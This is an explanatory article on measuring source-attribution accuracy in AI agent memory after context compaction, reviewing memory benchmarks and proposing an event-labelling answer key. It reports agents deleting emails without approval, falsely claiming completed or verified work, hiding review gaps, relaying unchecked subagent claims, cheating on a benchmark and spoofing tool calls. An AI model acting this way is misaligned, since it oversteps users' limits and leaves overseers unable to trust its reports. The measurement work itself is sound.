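# Measuring Source Attribution Accuracy in Agent Memory After Compaction

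## What compaction does to an agent's record of its past

Context compaction replaces an AI agent's full working history with a shorter text, and the agent continues from that text. An agent here is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Over hours of work, its history comes to include things it did, things that users or documents told it, conclusions it drew, and plans it had not yet carried out. Source attribution accuracy is how accurately the agent can still assign each remembered event to the right one of these kinds after compaction. Psychologists have studied the same ability in people since the early 1980s, and their experiments provide a method for measuring it in agents.

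### Why agents compact

A language model can read only a limited amount of text in one call. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent rebuilds the model's input for every call, and while the history is short it sends the full history, including the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of every command. In a long task, the history outgrows the window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer limit, context rot, which is the decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows. Context rot often makes the usable window much smaller than the nominal one. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that long histories also make the model slower to produce each token.

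Developers therefore set agents to compact early and often. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent pauses, a language model summarises the history, the summary replaces it, and the agent resumes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this whenever its token count crosses a threshold below the window, then displays a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries measures that need less compute, such as compressing bulky command outputs, before it has a model summarise the rest.

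The log, meaning the complete record before compaction, usually survives on disk, but the agent stops working from it because doing so would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues take a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and suppose that the agent writes a new 100,000-token summary of it for each question. At the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each question would cost $13, and writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Instead, the agent summarises the log once and continues from that summary. At the next compaction, it summarises the summary together with whatever has happened since.

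### What a summary contains

Most of these summaries do more than record the past. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, is typical. It calls for a "handoff summary" covering progress and key decisions, important context and constraints, what remains to be done, and any data needed to continue. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examines 29 such prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that 21 request decisions or next steps. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user asks, and exact identifiers. None is for actions the agent has completed or claims that someone else made.

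Min and Chen also checked whether a tool output or the previous summary established each entry in OpenClaw's summaries. They found no such support for 3.4% of entries under exact identifiers and 67.7% of open to-dos. Both figures are upper bounds because the model judging support erred toward finding none. A to-do without support may also be a sensible plan. This matters because the summaries put plans and facts in the same text, and according to Min and Chen, the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

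The format of the new context makes this worse. Each log entry is labelled as a user message, model reply, tool call or tool result. In the *RECAP* setup, the agent keeps the original task prompt and the last action with its result, and receives the summary as a new user message. Whatever the summary retains of the agent's other actions, inputs, conclusions and intentions therefore appears under the user's label, and an entry's origin is lost unless the summary states it.

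The agent also has trouble noticing errors in its summary, because compaction removed the text that could expose them. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that such errors are not detectable from the compacted context alone. An agent that can search its stored log could in principle check the summary, but it would first need a reason to doubt it. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses "summarization drift" to mean the loss of rare details over successive summaries. In its hypothetical example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first compression but is gone by the third. Another survey, *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), reports that measurements of repeated compaction hardly exist.

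### Four kinds of event in one log

The invented log below, from before compaction, illustrates the kinds of event. The agent's task is to move a company's database, `orders`, to a new version.

| Step | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ran a backup command on `orders`. The command returned a success code and the name of the backup file. | performed |
| 2 | The user wrote that staging, the trial copy of the system, already runs the new version. | reported |
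| 3 | The agent found no mention of the table `legacy_coupons` in the code and concluded that the table is unused. | inferred |
| 4 | The agent wrote that it would run the tests after the migration. Compaction took place before it did. | planned |

A performed event is an action the agent carried out, as shown by an executed call and its result in the log. A reported event is something the agent was told by a user or another agent, or read in a document or tool output. An inferred event is something the agent concluded without having done it, observed it or been told it. A planned event is an action the agent intended or proposed but had not carried out before compaction. A single step in a real log can include more than one type (in step 3, the code search is performed and only the conclusion is inferred), so scoring needs explicit labelling rules.

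Now suppose two summarisers compress this log. The first writes:

> I backed up orders. The user said staging already runs the new version. I infer that the legacy_coupons table is unused. I still need to run the tests.

The second writes:

> The backup of orders is complete. Staging already runs the new version. The table legacy_coupons is unused. The test run is complete.

Both texts include all four events, so a test of content recall gives them the same score. An agent that continues from the first text will probably check staging before relying on it, hesitate before deleting the table, and run the tests. An agent that continues from the second has no reason to do any of these things. Only the last sentence of the second text is plainly false. The claims about staging and the table may well be true, but the text omits that nobody checked the staging claim and that the claim about the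 table is a guess.

Ordinary fact-checking does not catch the loss of an entry's source. Min and Chen found that supported and unsupported entries in their summaries were correct at nearly the same rate, 92.2% against 90.6%, so whether an entry has a source is largely separate from whether it is correct. Even when about 90% of its entries are correct, an agent needs to know where they came from to decide which ones to verify.

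A summariser that drops the classes does so because nothing in its instructions or training made it keep them, and hardly ever for lack of space. The first summary is eight words longer than the second. Naming one of four classes takes at most two bits per event (log₂ 4 = 2), far fewer than describing the event takes.

### Event memory and source memory

Psychologists have long distinguished item memory from source memory. Item memory, or event memory as it applies to agents, is knowing that something is in the history. Source memory is knowing where, when or how it got there, which for an agent means knowing which of the four classes the event belongs to. The second summary above preserves all of the event memory but almost none of the source memory.

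Either item memory or source memory can be good while the other is poor. Guo, Shubeck and Hu (2021), in *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory*, reviewed the human evidence and found experiments in which the two improve together, others in which one improves at the expense of the other, and others in which they are independent. A good score on one therefore doesn't reliably indicate a good score on the other. The same applies to agents. A benchmark might show that a summary preserves 95% of the facts in a log without showing whether any of them still has its source attached.

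Event memory can fail by itself. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service, stated that later questions would only concern which items had been in the list, and then asked them. The answers were close to random guessing, and far worse than those from a Bloom filter of the same size (a compact data structure for such yes-or-no questions). A bare list that long is probably harder to summarise than a task history in which a few events stand out. Still, a measure of source memory has to allow for missing events, because nobody can assign a class to an event that the summary no longer contains.

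The standard account of how people judge the origins of their memories comes from *Source Monitoring*, a 1993 review article by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay in *Psychological Bulletin*. Its central claim is that memories do not come with labels stating their origin. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain the mechanism in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*. When people remember an event, they recall some of its features, such as sights and sounds, place and time, feelings, and the mental work that went into it. They compare these with what they expect of memories from different sources. Memories of perceived events tend to be rich in sensory detail, and memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of deliberate thought. People make most of these judgments quickly but reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. The same process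 produces both correct judgments and errors, and errors become more likely when the sources are similar or the features that distinguish them have faded.

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for distinguishing self-generated memories, such as thoughts and imaginings, from memories with an external source. The later framework includes it as a special case. For the migration agent, separating the user's claim about staging from its own conclusion about the table is reality monitoring. Separating the backup it ran from the tests it meant to run is closer to another of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, in which a person wonders whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

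The framework also applies to compaction, except that a summary can contain labels that human memory lacks, such as "the user said" or "still to do". The agent only has to read these labels if the summariser writes them. Otherwise it has to judge, as people do, from whatever features remain, such as a file name, a success code or the confidence of the wording. These clues are weak because a user's remark can be as specific as a command's output, and compaction tends to remove the details that mark an action as done. This doesn't establish that language models weigh features the way people do, but the methods from human research for posing the questions and scoring the answers work whatever happens inside the model.

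### What a score has to capture

Testing the summary's text and testing the agent that relies on it are separate measurements of how well source classes survive compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues' formal model treats compaction as two functions. A condenser, Cond, turns the history X into a short message, and an interpreter, Int, answers a later question q from that message alone, so the answer is Int(Cond(X), q). For source memory, q is whether an event took place and, if so, which class it belongs to. A wrong answer can come from either function, because the summary may have lost the class or the agent may misread a class that the summary contains.

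The share of logged events that end up with the right class is not enough to measure source attribution accuracy. An invented example shows why, using three summaries of a log of 100 events, of which 80 are performed, 10 reported, 6 inferred and 4 planned.

| Summary | Events kept | Right class among those kept | Overall accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 20 events missing |
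| B | 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | every reported, inferred and planned event recorded as performed |
| C | 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 20 performed events recorded as planned |

Summary A has gaps, but everything in it is reliable. An agent that continues from C will repeat work it has already done, which is harmless for a backup but expensive for a payment. B is the most dangerous of the three because it records four intentions as completed actions and ten claims by others as the agent's own actions. B also contains no source information. A summariser that labelled every entry "performed" without reading the log would do just as well, because most events in this log were performed. Scoring events kept and classes right separately distinguishes A from the other two, but distinguishing B from C requires looking at the direction of the errors.

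Human studies report separate scores for this reason. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) presented 45 people with the first halves of familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants saw or heard the second word in some pairs and had to supply it themselves in others. Later they classified each second word as perceived, imagined or new. The study measured how often people recognised old pairs, corrected for false alarms on new ones; how often they named the right source for the pairs they recognised; and which way their source errors ran. A single percentage of correct answers would have hidden two findings. Recognition was better for words the participants had supplied themselves (89.8% against 82.8%), but when people got the source wrong, they were more likely to take an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

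## What current memory and compaction benchmarks score

Garrison and colleagues could score recognition and source separately because their participants had to name a source for each word. Benchmarks for agent memory systems rarely provide such data. They consist of questions about a long history, and a system earns a point when its answer contains the right content. A few questions depend on who said or did something, but evaluators often leave them out, and the scoring rules mix source memory with other abilities.

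### How memory tests award points

Four benchmarks recur in papers on long-term agent memory. LoCoMo (2024) consists of two-person conversations that a language model generated from invented personas and human annotators then checked. *LongMemEval* (2024) uses chats between a user and an AI assistant. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which has histories of several lengths, starting at 100,000 tokens. The table shows what each benchmark contains, with question counts for LoCoMo and LongMemEval taken from *ContextFact* (2026) and *SGMem* (2025).

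| Benchmark | History the system reads | Questions | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations, up to 35 sessions each | 841 on a single fact, 321 on dates and order, 282 combining several facts, 96 drawing on background knowledge, 446 without an answer ("adversarial") | an answer close to the reference; for adversarial questions, a refusal |
| LongMemEval (version S) | about 115,000 tokens of chat per question | 133 across sessions, 133 on time, 78 on facts that changed, 70 on what the user said, 56 on what the assistant said, 30 on the user's preferences | an answer that matches the stored fact |
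| BEAM (100K version) | 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens | 400 in ten categories, including contradiction resolution, event ordering and abstention | the average mark over the items of a rubric |

The fourth benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, comes from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025). It feeds long texts to an agent as a series of turns and tests accurate retrieval, test-time learning, long-range understanding and selective forgetting. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes accurate retrieval as factual recall and reasoning over several facts, and selective forgetting as revising a memory after an update that contradicts it.

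To answer a typical LongMemEval question, such as "What degree did I graduate with?", the system has to find where the user mentioned the degree in the history. *Beyond Recall* (2026) observes that every target answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone literally stated in the conversation. In one BEAM conversation, a plan is set for 3 PM and changed to 4 PM ten pages later, and the right answer is 4 PM. This is harder than looking up a degree, but the answer is still a piece of content.

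In BEAM, a judge model marks each rubric item 1, 0.5 or 0, and the question's score is the average. Event-ordering questions are instead scored by the rank correlation between the system's order and the true one. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), which reports a memory engine's results on BEAM, at first used the rubric average for these questions too, which made its overall score about four points too high.

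LoCoMo answers usually get three scores. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, report all three: two measures of word overlap with the reference answer, F1 and BLEU-1, and a judge model's verdict on whether the answer and the reference mean the same. F1 combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

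F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Word-overlap scoring penalizes an agent for reporting its sources. Suppose the migration agent has to describe the table `legacy_coupons`, and the reference answer is "unused". The answer "unused" scores 1. The more informative answer "inferred to be unused" has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. A judge model would probably accept both answers, in which case including the source would not raise the score.

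Current memory and compaction benchmarks mostly test recall. *MemoryArena* (2026) groups LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench as tests of whether a model retains and recalls information from earlier interactions. Meta's technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes its BEAM evaluation as a direct recall task, with the entire conversation in the model's context.

### The questions that depend on source

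LoCoMo has the most material of this kind, because its conversations have two speakers. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) lists working out who said or experienced what as one of the demands of LoCoMo's multi-hop questions. That is source memory in a narrow sense, but the system under test took no part in the conversation and read all of it afterwards. Every event is therefore "reported" in the migration log's terms, and a system that always gave that label would never be wrong. This means LoCoMo cannot show whether an agent confuses what it did with what it was told.

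The adversarial questions come closer to testing source memory. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) describes them as questions with no answer in the data and gives 1 point if the reply contains the phrase "no information available" and 0 otherwise. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) scores replies from 0 to 3 and gives 0 to a reply that presents the wrong answer stored with the question as true. Neither paper explains how the false premises are created. An obvious method would be to ask about something one speaker did as if the other had done it. A system that remembered the event but not who did it would accept the false premise. Even so, the score would be a poor measure of source memory, because a system that remembers nothing also replies that it has no information and earns full marks.

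Evaluations often exclude these questions from scoring. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives two reasons: most of the systems it compares do not support them, and they test whether a system can detect unanswerable questions, which is outside the paper's scope. Both reasons are fair for a paper on retrieval. The paper also focuses on four of LongMemEval's six question types, which do not include questions about what the assistant said.

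Those 56 assistant questions, 11% of LongMemEval-S, are the only ones in the four benchmarks that specifically test recall of the system's own past output. A memory system that stores facts about the user but discards the assistant's replies loses points on them. However, the questions are scored on the content of the reply, so a system that has stored the assistant's restaurant recommendation as the user's own suggestion can still answer correctly.

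Abstention items in LongMemEval and BEAM ask about something the history does not contain. They work like foils in a human memory experiment, which are plausible events that never occurred, used to measure how often a participant falsely claims to remember something. These items test event memory, but a source test also needs them because an agent that claims to remember anything it is asked about will also assign sources to events that never happened. Abstention scores are hard to isolate in LongMemEval. Its six question types already add up to all 500 questions, so the abstention items must be included in those types, and a table of scores by type does not show them separately.

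### A design built on source monitoring

The paper by Jin and colleagues shows that an evaluation can be far removed from the idea behind a system. Drawing on the 1993 review by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, they argue that agents make source-monitoring errors because agents store their history as undifferentiated text, in which observed evidence and the model's own inferences look alike. Their remedy, MemIR, stores three kinds of unit. Spans are verbatim passages from the history. Cues are names, times and topics that help with searching. Claims are facts that a language model writes from the spans, and each claim must point to at least one span that supports it. A search may match any unit, but the model that writes the answer receives only claims and their evidence. If these are not enough to answer the question, the model is instructed to reply that the evidence is insufficient.

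Jin and colleagues then tested MemIR on LoCoMo, without the adversarial questions, and on BEAM-100K. On BEAM, MemIR averaged 48.26 out of 100, against 40.68 for the next best system. Its widest margins were in abstention (37.5 against 25.0) and contradiction resolution (32.3 against 20.6). On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, MemIR had higher judge scores on single facts (89.5 against 87.4) and temporal questions (84.6 against 80.7). On multi-hop questions, where speaker attribution matters most, it scored 70.2, below the best rival's 74.8.

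These gains in answering questions are real, and large on BEAM, but they are weak evidence about how accurately MemIR attributes sources. MemIR also searches by keyword and by meaning, reorders the results with a separate model, and has a language model choose the final handful. Any of these steps could raise the scores by finding the right passage more often. Jin and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time, including the claims and the cues, but again measured the effect on answer scores. They say in their abstract that MemIR is particularly strong on tasks that require source tracking, but neither benchmark has a category in which the answer is a source.

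A system can also store evidence for a claim without the answering model recognizing what kind of evidence it is. If the user wrote that staging runs the new version, MemIR would store the claim "staging runs the new version" with a pointer to the user's message. The pointer keeps the source class recoverable, which most summaries do not, but it does not establish that the answering model will treat the claim as hearsay. A direct test would ask that model where each claim came from, once with the supporting spans in view and once without them. The published results could come from a system with excellent source memory or from one that has only become better at retrieval.

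### Benchmarks that locate the error

Two 2026 benchmarks evaluate steps inside the memory system as well as its final answer. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to check, for each memory that a question requires, whether the system stored it, whether the critical details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the answering model used it correctly. On 100 examples that the researchers also graded by hand, the judge chose the right error type 98.4% of the time.

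One of MemFail's tasks is close to a source test. The system reads a short essay about a fictional person, such as Yuki Tanaka, who refuses shellfish because of an allergy. It then answers questions such as "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?", where the correct reply is that it has no information about Noah Brooks. About half of the task's 300 questions are misleading in this way. Attributing Yuki's allergy to Noah is a misattribution, but the grading scheme has no separate category for that error. The storage check deliberately accepts a fact attached to the wrong person as stored, and counts any loss of critical detail as a summarisation failure. A fact with the wrong owner can therefore fall into the same category as a fact that lost its severity, such as "deathly allergic" shortened to "allergic".

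In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded every operation of four memory systems on questions from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem, and collected 1,514 errors. For 160 failures, human annotators identified the earliest operation that caused the wrong answer. The resulting benchmark, MemTraceBench, tests whether a model can find that operation. The better of their two methods, running on GPT-5.4, found it in 46% of cases. Because every case begins with a wrong answer, the benchmark misses source attribution errors that leave the answer correct. If the migration agent correctly tells a colleague that staging runs the new version, but wrongly believes that it checked staging itself, the case would not be included.

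*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets and finds none that evaluates the whole path from evidence through an agent's actions and memory to its conclusions. A benchmark that doesn't cover the whole path could test one link well, such as whether a stored memory still leads back to its source. The finding is also limited by the survey's method, which followed citations from fifteen starting works and relied on the surveyors' own coverage ratings, without an independent second coder.

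### What compaction tests score

The simplest way to test compaction is to give an agent a long task and check whether it still succeeds. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran coding agents on three such benchmarks and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Agents compacted more often at lower thresholds, and the GPT models did so 15 to 28 times per run at 160,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

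The summaries lost task rules even though the scores stayed steady. ProgramBench, in which the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, gives three rules in its first message: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had a judge model check each summary for these rules. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. Cheating began before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules caused it.

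Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent can recover after compaction. Its goal is fixed and its work is on disk, so it can reread its files, but the rules exist only in the text that compaction discards. The same reasoning extends to source classes. Files and test reports are traces of performed events, so an agent that has forgotten an action can often rediscover it by checking them. Nothing on disk records that a claim came from the user or that a conclusion was a guess. Task success is therefore least sensitive to the source classes that depend on the summary.

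A second kind of test plants an instruction in the history and checks whether it survives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with what they call side constraints, instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" that limit how an agent may pursue its task. Their test suite is called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper, *Lost in Compaction*). To score retention, a judge model decides whether or not the summary contains the meaning of the constraint. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the planted constraints. To score compliance, a model with the summary in its context chooses between two options, only one of which respects the constraint. In the tool-use scenario it chose correctly 54.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, compared with 98.4% when the researchers put the constraint back after the summary.

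Because a model may respect a constraint by chance or habit, the researchers also correct for a baseline. Their effective retention is

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

where c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_full is compliance with the full history but without the constraint, and c_ub is compliance with the constraint restored. A value of 0 means that the constraint had no effect after compaction, and 1 that nothing was lost. Any test of source memory needs a similar correction, since an agent can also name the right class by habit.

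An experiment with an email inbox links the loss to behaviour. The user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The constraint was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. These percentages are rough because the sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each with five different prompts to continue.

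The 17% seems to conflict with another result from Salle and colleagues, who found that compaction preserved 81% of users' constraints in 44 real coding sessions. Part of the difference comes from which constraints are counted. More than a third of their 269 constraints were feature requirements, which say what to build and were lost only 6.2% of the time. Side constraints exclude these by definition. Instructions on how to work were lost 35.9% of the time, and instructions on what to leave alone 36.8%. Even these survived far more often than constraints did in the tests of Wang and colleagues, where no method kept more than 28.6% of those that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the different models used to write the summaries.

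Neither study measures whether compaction preserves who gave an instruction. "Emails are not to be deleted yet" and "The user forbade deleting emails until they confirm" both count as retaining the instruction. An agent might well treat the first as its own plan, which it is free to change.

A third approach is to question the agent directly after compaction. *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), from the software company Factory, describes a framework with four types of question: recall ("What was the original error message?"), artifact ("Which files have we modified?"), continuation ("What should we do next?") and decision ("What did we decide?"). A judge model grades the answers from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, and the overall score is their unweighted average. On more than 36,000 messages from real sessions, Factory's own method scored 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's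 3.35. All three did worst on the artifact trail, the record of which files the agent had read, created or changed, with scores from 2.19 to 2.45.

The artifact and continuation probes come closer to testing source memory than anything in the long-term memory tests. The grading criteria cover which files the agent modified and whether it is aware of pending tasks, so an agent that reports a planned edit as finished should lose points on both. Two design features weaken this check. The probes are worded in terms of what "we" modified or decided, which merges the user's actions with the agent's. The judge also sees the compacted text but receives a reference answer only when one is available. Without it, a summary that wrongly lists the edit as done makes the agent's wrong answer look well supported.

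### The migration log under these rules

The labelled migration summary keeps the source of each claim, while the flat one states everything as fact. The table applies the scoring rules above to invented questions about both summaries, assuming that a judge grades by meaning.

| Test item and its model | Answer from the labelled summary | Answer from the flat summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which version does staging run?" (LongMemEval) | the new one, the user said | the new one | both full marks |
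| "Which version does the billing database run?" (LoCoMo, adversarial) | no information available | no information available | both full marks |
| "What do we know about `legacy_coupons`?" with the rubric item "unused" (BEAM) | inferred to be unused | unused | both full marks |
| The migrated database works at the end (task success) | works | works, if the untested code is sound | possibly the same |
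| "What should we do next?" (Factory, continuation) | run the tests | finish up | the labelled summary wins |

Both summaries score 100% on a test made of the first three rows. If word overlap replaced the judge, the labelled summary would score lower, because its extra words reduce its precision. The continuation probe separates the two summaries only through the tests that never ran. It misses the staging claim and the guess about the table, because its reference answer is unlikely to mention any effect they have on what the agent should do next. Detecting them requires items written for the purpose, such as those in AuthMem-Bench for reported claims and CompAct-Bench for plans and inferences. Without such items, the difference appears only if the guess is wrong, after the agent has dropped a table that something still uses.

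## Labelling each event as performed, reported, inferred or planned

To test whether an agent still treats its claim about `legacy_coupons` as a guess, the tester needs an answer key showing that it was one. The key lists the events in the log, the class of each, and the log entries that prove that class. Whoever writes it should work from the log alone and finish before any summary exists, so that a summary's wording cannot influence which events are listed.

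### From log to event list

Building the key takes six steps.

1. Fix the moment of compaction and number every log entry before it. Later entries do not count, even when they show how something turned out.
2. Mark the entries that can contain events. The survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues supplies a usable checklist: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, and messages between agents.
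3. Split each marked entry into atomic events, each a single statement that can be right or wrong by itself. Copy names, numbers and dates exactly.
4. Record how the agent came to know of each event, whether it had happened, and which entries prove this.
5. Follow every plan and every running job forward to the moment of compaction, and enter its status at that moment.
6. Merge repeated mentions of the same event, and keep all their entry numbers.

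How finely the author splits the log affects the scores. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an agent's answer attributes its claims to the right sources. The program first splits the answer into claims, much as the author splits the log into events. Its rule-based splitter produced 382 claims from the answers to 59 test questions, where a separate extraction had found 263. It recovered 93.5% of those 263, but more than a third of its own claims matched none of them. If a key splits one backup command into three events (the command, the file name and the time), a summary that leaves out the backup loses three points for one omission. A comparison therefore has to use the same list of events for every summary.

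### Channel and status

The four classes combine two pieces of information, which the key should record separately. Channel is how the event reached the agent, whether through its own act, a user, a tool, a document, another agent or its own reasoning. Status is the event's state at compaction, whether it had happened, had failed, was intended or was only believed. For a state of affairs, "happened" means that it holds. When someone else is the source, the key records the status they stated, whether or not they were right. The table below applies both fields to the migration log, with two more invented entries as steps 5 and 6.

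| Event | Channel | Status | Proof | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent backed up `orders`. | own act | happened | step 1: call, success code, file name | performed |
| Staging runs the new version. | user | happened | step 2: message | reported |
| The agent searched the code for `legacy_coupons` and found nothing. | own act | happened | step 3: call and empty result | performed |
| `legacy_coupons` is unused. | own reasoning | believed | step 3: the agent's conclusion | inferred |
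| The agent will run the tests. | own reasoning | intended | step 4: statement, no call | planned |
| The agent tried to restore the backup on a trial server, but the disk was full. | own act | failed | step 5: call and error message | performed |
| Priya will switch off the old server on Friday. | user | intended | step 6: message | reported |

An event's source and status determine its class. Anything that comes from a user, tool, document or other agent is reported, whatever its status. Events that come from the agent's own reasoning are either planned or inferred, depending on their status.

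A single label is not enough for the entry about Priya. "Reported" is correct, but a summary could keep that label and still wrongly state that, according to the user, the old server is off. "Planned" would be worse, because the agent might take the shutdown for its own job. The failed restore also needs its status, because "performed" alone would suggest that the agent has tested the backup.

The channel also distinguishes claims within the same class. If the agent had queried staging and read the version from the output, "staging runs the new version" would still be a reported event, but its channel would be a tool instead of the user. An agent has good reason to trust that output more than the user's recollection. Evaluators can test for only the four classes and use the channel and status fields to help explain errors.

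### Evidence that an action took place

A call record shows that the agent requested an action, and the result usually shows whether the action worked, though it can mislead. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. One task was to create a "hub" in Box, a page that groups files, and add eight files to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong part of the interface. The response contained only empty fields, but the exit code was 0, which means only that the program sending the request ended normally. The model then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result.

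Agent-Diff catches such cases by taking a snapshot of the service's database before and after the run and listing every row that the agent added, deleted or changed. The task passes only if the agent made the expected changes and no others. This evidence is stronger than an exit code, but it misses actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. In a real company, a colleague could also have made the change, although the isolated copies used in the tests rule this out.

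In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a mechanical test of whether an agent had read a file. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, with 100 to 519 files each. For each file, they identified the lines that occur in no other file of the task. If one of these lines appears in a tool result, they count the file as touched. A file name or a command that mentions the file is not enough.

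Across 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 (67.9%). Of those 774 runs, the final answer claimed a complete review in 52.8%, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. The coverage figures come from the transcripts, but a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided what each answer claimed. The judge gave the same verdict in all eight repetitions for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it is consistent but not that human readers would agree with it. These rates apply to demanding tasks, since simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

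These results mean that the answer key cannot treat the agent's own prose as proof that an event was performed. They also show that false claims can arise without compaction, because the files in every task fitted into each proprietary model's context window. If the key misses a false claim already in the log and the summariser copies it, the test will wrongly attribute the error to the summariser.

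The verb used for an event must also match the evidence. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines. Its claim to have read them all passed the test, which requires only one line per file. A key should record that the agent "opened" these files. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Compilation is therefore a performed event for all 221 modules, and reading is a performed event for at most 136.

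Even call records are only as reliable as the system that stores them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The key should therefore draw on records that the agent cannot write to. The survey by Wang and colleagues found little reporting of traces protected against tampering, so few systems seem to guarantee this.

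### Deciding the hard cases

The key lists a failed call, such as a write to a full disk, as a performed event and includes the failure in its description. Listing it as planned would hide the attempt, and an agent whose memory also omitted the attempt would probably run into the same full disk. If the agent wrote that it would try again, the retry is a separate planned event.

A killed call leaves a request in the log but no result. An interrupted migration, for example, may have changed half the rows, so only the state of the environment can show what happened. If a snapshot or a later query shows an effect, the key records that part as performed. If nothing can show what happened, the event stays on the list as unresolved and does not count towards any score. For a job still running at compaction, "the agent started the import" is performed, but "the import finished" is not yet an event,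 even if the import finishes a minute later.

If the agent carried out a plan before compaction, the key lists one performed event and cites both the earlier statement of the plan and the call that carried it out. If the agent carries out the plan after compaction, the event is labelled planned in the key for this compaction and performed in the key for the next one. Each compaction therefore needs its own key, because reusing the first would count a correct memory of finished work as an error. An abandoned plan belongs to none of the four classes. The key marks it as dropped, so a summary that still lists it as open loses a point.

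When a main agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the delegation is one event, labelled performed, and the subagent's account of its work is another, labelled reported. The account keeps that label even if the subagent's own log proves it true, because the main agent has only been told about the work. Smyth and colleagues instead count a file as touched if either the main agent or a subagent read it. That suits their question of whether the run as a whole covered the files, but a source test using this rule could not distinguish what the main agent checked from what a subagent told it.

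According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In their own controlled experiment, average coverage was 86.9% of files in runs that were not allowed to delegate and 97.3% in runs that had to. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8% with delegation, though the increase was statistically reliable only for the Claude models. A good report separates what the main agent did from what its subagents reported. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote that six parallel reviews had covered all 221 files and that it had then re-verified every serious finding itself. If the log contains calls for that second check, they count as events performed by the main agent.

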